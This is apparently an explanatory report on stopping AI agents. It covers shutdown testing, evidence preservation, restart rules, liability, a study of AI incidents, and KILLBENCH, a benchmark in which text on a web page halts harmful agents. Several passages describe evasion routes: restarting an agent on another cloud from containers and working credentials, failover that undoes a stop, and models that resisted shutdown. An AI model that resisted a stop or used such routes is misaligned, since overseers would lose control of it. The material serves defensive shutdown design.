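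Even systems that the fire had not destroyed came back slowly. On 2 October, only 110 of the 647 systems in the first count were running, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. At least 441 of the systems that officials had shut down as a precaution were therefore still offline. An authority that shuts down a whole building to stop one AI workload should expect the building's other customers to be without service for longer than the shutdown takes.

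The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where officials kept 858 terabytes of work files. Nobody had backed it up, because the ministry treated it as large, low-performance storage. A state audit published in September 2026 found that a large collection of fire agency data was also permanently lost, as *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026) reports. In October 2025 the center's director had reported no other significant loss of data, according to Asia Business Daily. The center had kept the original and the backup in the same room for 237 of the 709 systems. Only 54 systems had disaster recovery arrangements, and officials used seven of those. The auditors estimated the total loss at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), more than two thirds of it indirect, such as lost data and officials' lost working time.

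The committee has proposed recovery targets for government systems:

| Type of system | Recovery time | Recovery point | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| National core, such as resident registration | At most 1 hour | Real time | Two sites run at once |
| Essential public services, such as disease control | 3 to 12 hours | A few minutes | A second site waits on standby |
| Important administration, such as budgeting | 1 to 5 days | A few minutes | Copied data, restored on other servers |

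In October 2026 the interior ministry also announced a target of restoring the most important systems within one hour (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). It plans to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*).

Copying data to a second site in real time protects it from a fire but not from a faulty agent. If the shop agent records a wrong price, the second site receives it moments later. The German firm also needs older snapshots that neither the agent nor the copying software can overwrite. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and practice restoring them.

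### What to save before a stop

A careless recovery can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the firm restored the 14:00 snapshot onto the server where the agent ran, it would overwrite the disk that investigators need. It should restore the data onto a new server and leave the old disk untouched.

Before stopping the agent, the firm should try to copy

- the server's working memory and the queue of waiting tasks,
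- the agent's saved memory, its instructions and its log of tool calls,
- the exact versions of the program, its settings and the large model, and
- a list of the agent's credentials and when it last used each one.

The firm should copy working memory first because it disappears when the server loses power. If the host can pause the virtual machine, the firm may be able to stop the agent quickly and still get a complete record, because pausing keeps the memory intact. If the host can't pause it, the firm should not let the agent keep making payments just to finish the copy.

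Other companies have the rest of the evidence, including the bank's login logs and the US developer's request logs. Many companies delete logs on a schedule, so the firm should immediately ask these companies to keep theirs. Only the developer can preserve the exact version of the large model, which is needed to rerun the incident properly.

Existing law requires little of this. Perez found no instrument that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops an AI system, apart from a Chinese duty to store the relevant records after a major security threat. The EU AI Act does require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, providers must also tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. The shop agent is not high-risk, so neither rule covers it. In the United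 States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights and operating data, but only after an order.

One reason for the gap is that these laws mostly treat a stop as a single event, such as pressing a button or taking a product off the market, and were written with little attention to the investigation and restart that follow.

### Who may allow a restart

None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorize a return to service or what evidence they need. A company that stops its own system can therefore usually restart it whenever it likes.

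Aviation has a stricter procedure. In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after Boeing changed the flight-control software. Airlines had to make the required changes to each aircraft before it carried passengers, and the agency had to approve their new pilot training. The agency had grounded the aircraft, and it also decided when the aircraft was safe, using conditions that airlines could check one by one.

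Before the firm restarts the shop agent, someone who doesn't depend on its sales should confirm that the firm can explain the fault and show a test that the old version fails and the repaired one passes. They should also confirm that the firm has replaced the agent's credentials, accounted for every copy, and matched its payment records against the bank's. Finally, they should check that the firm has reviewed the orders waiting on offline devices, because otherwise the restarted agent may send them all.

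The firm could then restart in stages, first letting the agent read records, then letting it place small orders in a few shops. The trial has to be fairly long to prove much. If the agent places *n* orders without an error, and errors occur independently, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean orders, the rate could still be 0.3%, or about seven bad orders an hour at the full speed of 40 orders a minute. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean orders, or twelve and a half hours at full speed. Even then, the result is useful only if the trial includes the kind of order that caused the trouble.

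Perez proposes that an authority's order to stop a workload should expire unless renewed and should state the conditions for resuming. He points out that Fable 5 returned in stages after a repair, although no statute required this.

An order against the Irish host might require it to keep the agent's program off for seven days, but allow an earlier restart if an independent engineer certified the repair. The expiry date protects the German firm from an authority that forgets about the case or has no evidence left. However, the firm could also wait out the week without repairing anything, then restart the same faulty program. A law could address this by making an unexplained failure to repair the program a reason to renew the order. Perez contrasts his proposal with Hadfield's registration scheme, in which a suspension would have no time limit. An open-ended suspension would remove the incentive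 to wait, but it would leave the firm with the whole burden of getting a mistaken order lifted.

### Liability for a wrongful stop

Suppose the authority was mistaken, the agent had no fault, and the German firm lost €50,000 in sales. Perez lists wrongful activation among the problems the law of stopping has to settle, but proposes no rule for who should pay. For now, who pays depends mostly on who asked for the stop.

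If a supplier obtains a temporary injunction from a German court and the injunction was unjustified from the start, the supplier must compensate the firm, even if the supplier acted in good faith. In the United States, Rule 65 generally requires a private party to put up security for such losses before a judge grants the order, but it exempts the federal government. American law also shields the government from most damages claims over discretionary official decisions. In Germany, a company can claim damages from the state if an official breached a duty intentionally or negligently, but a reasonable mistake is not enough.

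Contracts often limit claims between companies. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike crash at $500 million and sought damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike go ahead. The crash was an accident rather than a deliberate shutdown, but a customer cut off by mistake would probably face the same kind of cap. An official at a government agency that used the Daejeon center told the 국가인공지능전략위원회 that claiming damages was hard even for outages the center had caused.

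These rules affect whether anyone acts in time. The Irish host may earn a few hundred euros a month from the German firm, so if a mistaken suspension could cost it €50,000, it will probably wait for a court order even when it is fairly sure the agent is causing harm. If the host can never owe damages for a mistaken suspension, it has less reason to check before cutting off a customer.

Hindsight is also a poor test of whether a stop was wrongful. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of €1 million in damage was enough to justify a €50,000 suspension. If an authority ordered 20 such suspensions, about 19 would prove unnecessary, although each was reasonable when ordered. Making officials or hosts pay for those 19 would discourage the necessary one too. A fairer rule would protect a host that obeys a valid order and have the state compensate customers who did nothing wrong, since the public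 benefits from the precaution. The state would then have a financial reason to choose the narrowest stop that works. But compensation would need a limit, or an official might hesitate to stop a model with millions of paying users.

### Leaving a provider under the EU Data Act

The German firm might move to another host after a long or mistaken suspension. The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes reversibility in the contractual sense a legal right for cloud customers.

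The provider may require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has up to 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Afterwards, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. If the customer gives notice on 1 February 2027, it should normally be able to complete the move by 1 May and retrieve any remaining data until at least 31 May.

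Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch. After that date, it may not charge for the switch, including for transferring the data out. It may still charge the ordinary price of the service and a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

The firm can take its sales records, its settings and the agent program from Ireland. It has no right to the provider's trade secrets, so it can't use the Data Act to obtain the large model's weights from the US developer.

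Switching providers can also remove evidence, because contracts must guarantee that the old provider erases the customer's data after the retrieval period. If the firm leaves soon after an incident, an investigator who wants the logs held in Ireland needs to have them preserved before that period ends.

The firm would store its data in common formats and package its program in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs, to keep the option of leaving. The same preparation makes recovery easier if a data center burns down, but it also makes a shutdown easier to evade. The two months and 30 days limit how long the old provider can delay a customer, but the customer doesn't have to wait that long. Anyone with the container, a recent copy of the data and working credentials could start the agent on another cloud in minutes.

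A regulator that orders only the Irish host to stop the agent might therefore find it running in Singapore the same afternoon. The order should also forbid the German firm to restart the agent anywhere until it meets the conditions, and the firm's bank and suppliers should block the old credentials. The firm could still move its sales records to a new host, because the shops need them to trade and the records alone can't place purchase orders.

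## Testing whether a shutdown would work

The German firm may have a stop command, leases on its devices and an agreement with its host, but still not know whether these would stop the agent. A credible test has to produce five numbers.

| Measure | What to record | A figure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the last copy stops | Minutes from the first alert to the last action by any copy | Seconds until the servers acknowledge the command |
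| Share of copies reached | Copies stopped, divided by all copies running | Copies stopped, divided by copies on the firm's list |
| Proof of cessation | No activity in records that other companies keep | An empty list in the firm's own management tool |
| Harm caused by the stop | Lost sales, half-finished orders, other services that fail | Damage the agent did before the stop |
| Rate of false stops | How often harmless activity triggers a halt | How often the halt works on a faulty agent |

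Suppose an alert arrives at 14:00, staff order the shutdown at 14:20, and a copy they missed makes its last payment at 15:25, when its token expires. Measured from the alert to that last payment, the shutdown took 85 minutes. The firm might report two seconds if it measured only from the order to the servers' acknowledgement.

The measured share of copies that a shutdown reaches is only as accurate as the count of all copies. To check the count, an auditor can start 20 harmless test copies without telling the staff. If the staff find 18, they probably also miss about one in ten of the genuine copies that aren't on their list, provided the test copies are about as hard to find. With only 20 test copies, this estimate is rough, and the true share missed could be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

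A firm can stop an agent faster by shutting everything down at the first alert, but this causes more false stops. The shop agent places 57,600 orders a day at full speed. A monitor that wrongly flags one order in 100,000 would halt the service about four times a week.

### Proving that the agent has stopped

A server's reply that it has received a revocation doesn't prove that the agent has lost access. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) examines when the operator of a distributed agent may declare revocation complete, and considers gateways, the servers that pass an agent's tool calls to other services. A tester has to check that the agent's calls fail, because a gateway can keep using old permissions after the order goes out. The tester also has to check that other customers' calls succeed, because a gateway that refuses everyone would otherwise pass the test, and that nothing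 has changed in the outside systems.

Khan sets four conditions that engineers can test in the software that runs an agent:

- While the agent waits for a person's approval, it carries out none of the actions that need approval.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the agent resumes, each action happens at most once.
- Once the person who cancelled a run sees that it has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

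If a payment reaches the bank after the firm's screen shows that the run has ended, the software fails.

It is harder to prove that a model has been deleted than that it has stopped running. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Perez notes that the order relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, because outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy of a model remains. He also finds that the EU AI Act's duties to suspend or correct a system don't require anyone to confirm that it has stopped running.

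### Unannounced drills and deliberate faults

If everyone expects a drill, the right people will be at their desks with the right passwords, so the drill mainly tests the equipment. An unannounced drill also tests whether anyone notices the alert, whether the person on duty has the authority to order a halt, and whether that person uses it. One manager at each company should know the date and be able to call the drill off.

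The auditor could have the agent place a run of strange orders with a dummy supplier that the auditor controls. The orders would look like a real fault but cost nothing. The firm can practice more often on a separate copy of the service with pretend money. Because that copy won't have the real bank, thousands of shop devices or tired staff on a night shift, an occasional live drill is worth some lost sales.

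Engineers also test systems by deliberately breaking parts of them, which they call fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program, for example, switches off the company's servers at random to check that the service keeps running. A shutdown test passes only if the service stops. A team that has spent years preparing for Chaos Monkey may have built automatic recovery that undoes a stop command.

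During a drill, the auditor could block the staff's usual sign-in service, delay permission changes to one region, disconnect 200 shop devices, or schedule a job that restarts the agent at midnight. The auditor should start with one fault at a time and then combine them, because a backup may depend on the same part as the method it replaces.

AI models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, so a stop must work without the model's cooperation. The auditor can test this by replacing the agent with a program that ignores every request to exit and keeps retrying its tool calls.

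### The arithmetic of 100 sites

Suppose copies of an agent run at 100 sites, and a stop command works at each site 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 100 stop is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On average one site keeps running. For a 99% chance that all of them stop, each site would have to be 99.99% reliable.

Failures are often correlated. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shared models and infrastructure can make them happen together. In each row of the next table, every site still fails 1% of the time.

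| How the failures are related | All 100 stop | None stops |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 37% | Practically never |
| Half of each site's failures come from one shared cause | 60% | 0.5% |
| All of them come from one shared cause | 99% | 1% |
| Failover always restarts the agent at one site, chosen at random | 0% | Never |

If every site relies on the same sign-in service to accept the command, the formula underestimates the chance of a complete stop. It also doesn't show the 1% chance that the command stops nothing. With the failover system, the formula greatly overestimates the chance of a complete stop, because the agent always survives somewhere even though each site passes 99% of its tests.

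The formula also overstates how much backups help. Suppose the firm has three ways to stop the agent and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But if all three depend on a sign-in service that is down 2% of the time, they fail together about once in 50 attempts.

Shared causes also reduce what a firm can learn from drills. It takes about 300 independent stops without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a site's failure rate is below 1%. Three drills without a failure at all 100 sites produce 300 stops, but if one shared cause is behind every failure, they count as only three trials, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. The firm can find out much faster what happens when the shared part fails by deliberately breaking it.

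### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Drills test whether a particular stop works, while Perez's incident study measures how often anyone stops a harmful AI system at all. The May 2026 version of the database had 1,480 incidents since 2003. Perez used 80 to develop his method, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently coded the remaining 1,400. He removed 187 of those because AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

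The 972 incidents without a stop make up about 80% of these. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall hit a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the harm was already done, so the incident counts as having no stop.

Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the other 241 incidents, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58 systems, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Built-in technical stops accounted for only 32. Testing only the switch therefore leaves out the people and institutions responsible for most of the recorded stops.

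Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. The next table breaks down the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but the legal authority or technical capacity to carry it out was missing.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
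| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Some of the physical harms came from chatbots and similar systems rather than accidents with machines. These systems accounted for 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

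Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also rechecked 24 harder cases where the models had agreed and changed five of them, so two models can make the same mistake.

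The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up well. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. Perez settled the remaining doubtful cases against his own argument, and settling them the other way raises the overall share from 80% to about 86%.

The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and it depends on his rule for deepfakes and similar content. When he reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the overall legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical would reduce the legal share to 41%. The technical gap among agents depends much less on this rule, but it is based on only 35 incidents.

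The database contains publicly reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later. Cases where an operator quietly stopped a system before it did any harm are less likely to appear. The 80% figure is not the probability that an attempted shutdown fails, both because of this gap and because nobody attempted a shutdown in many of the incidents. The study also doesn't measure how quickly or completely the 241 stops worked, and it can't show that officials who lacked a legal power would have used it if they'd had it.

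People stopped 32% of the agents but only 18% of the systems that were neither agents nor decision aids. Perez says the evidence can't show whether people were warier of autonomous systems or those systems were more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. In one of them, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. So few cases are weak evidence about newer and more capable agents.

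### Stopping someone else's agent with text on a web page

If an agent misuses a website, the site's owner can change what the agent reads there but can't switch off the servers it runs on. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) introduced KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a page can halt a harmful agent. They gave agents 550 harmful instructions, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws, and placed the text on the second page each agent visited. They then gave agents 250 ordinary tasks to see whether the same text stopped harmless work.

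| Text on the page | Harmful agents that stopped at once on reading it | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Text found by automated search (AutoGuard) | 47% | 22% |
| Handwritten command | 46% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimized on another model | 4% | 48% |

The halt rates are averages over several models and kinds of agent, and they exclude agents that refused the task before reaching the text. The figures for ordinary tasks come from one model, GPT-5.2.

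Results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the four texts, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of trials and Google's Gemma 4 in 9%. The best single result was 98%, for AutoGuard against a Grok 4.3 agent that could also read images. But AutoGuard's success against a text-only Grok agent fell from 71% to 31% when the attacker told the agent in advance to ignore such messages. The legal warning stopped almost none of the agents built on a model whose safety training had been removed.

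False stops are an even bigger problem. If 1,000 agents running GPT-5.2 visited a site and one of them was harmful, AutoGuard would stop the harmful one about half the time and block about 566 legitimate tasks by the others. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms, which would reduce the damage but still stop harmless agents on those pages.

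The halt rates are also upper limits, because the experiment ensured that agents saw the text, while a real agent might never open that page. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and measured whether the agent stopped, not whether it did any harm. Text on a page may give a website owner some protection when nothing else is available, but it works only if the model complies, so the German firm should not count it among its ways to stop the shop agent.

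### What California's independent verifiers could add

A company that tests its own shutdown has an interest in a good result. In September 2026 California passed a law, SB 813, to create "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. The auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the companies can't control the auditors. The state must also set out procedures for suspending auditors that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings.

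A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not audit the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

The framework could help with shutdown tests because verifiers must tell the state which measurements and methods they use. If all verifiers timed a shutdown from the first alert to the last action, customers and officials could compare companies. Companies also have some reason to take part, since a court may consider an audit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone later sues over harm from the system.

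But SB 813 doesn't mention shutdown, and no company has to hire a verifier. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A verifier can't enter a company that declines, so the companies with the worst procedures could stay out. The framework would matter more if the legislature adopted the November recommendation to require verified shutdown procedures.

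The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was writing its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being developed. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. Other states are trying different approaches. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Connecticut will run a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers from 2027 to 2030.

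Perez argues that outside evaluators need enforceable rights to inspect models and test procedures, challenge the findings and get an answer from the supervising authority. For a shutdown test, the auditor would also need access to the host, the bank and the developer, because the German firm's records can't show what happened on their systems.

### A checklist for the shop agent

An auditor could make most of these checks during one unannounced drill. The time limits come from the example's 65-minute token delay and 24-hour device leases.

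| Check | What the auditor does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Triggers an alert at 3 a.m. | Nobody who may order a halt responds within ten minutes |
| Time to the last action | Sends test payments to a dummy supplier | A payment arrives more than 65 minutes after the order |
| Proof of cessation | Hides a test copy, then checks the host's, developer's and bank's records | Staff declare the shutdown complete while the test copy is still running |
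| Shop devices | Takes 200 devices offline before the drill | A device still answers customers after its 24-hour lease ends |
| No automatic restart | Leaves nightly jobs and deployment tools in place and watches for a week | A copy returns without a new decision |
| Independence from the model | Replaces the agent with a program that ignores requests to exit | The program keeps running or making tool calls |
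| Shared faults | Blocks the host's management tools and the staff's usual sign-in | Staff have no other way to stop payments |
| Harm from the stop | Compares payments at the tills with the sales records | A customer has paid for an order that nobody recorded |
| False stops | Feeds the monitor records from a busy week without faults | The monitor orders a halt |
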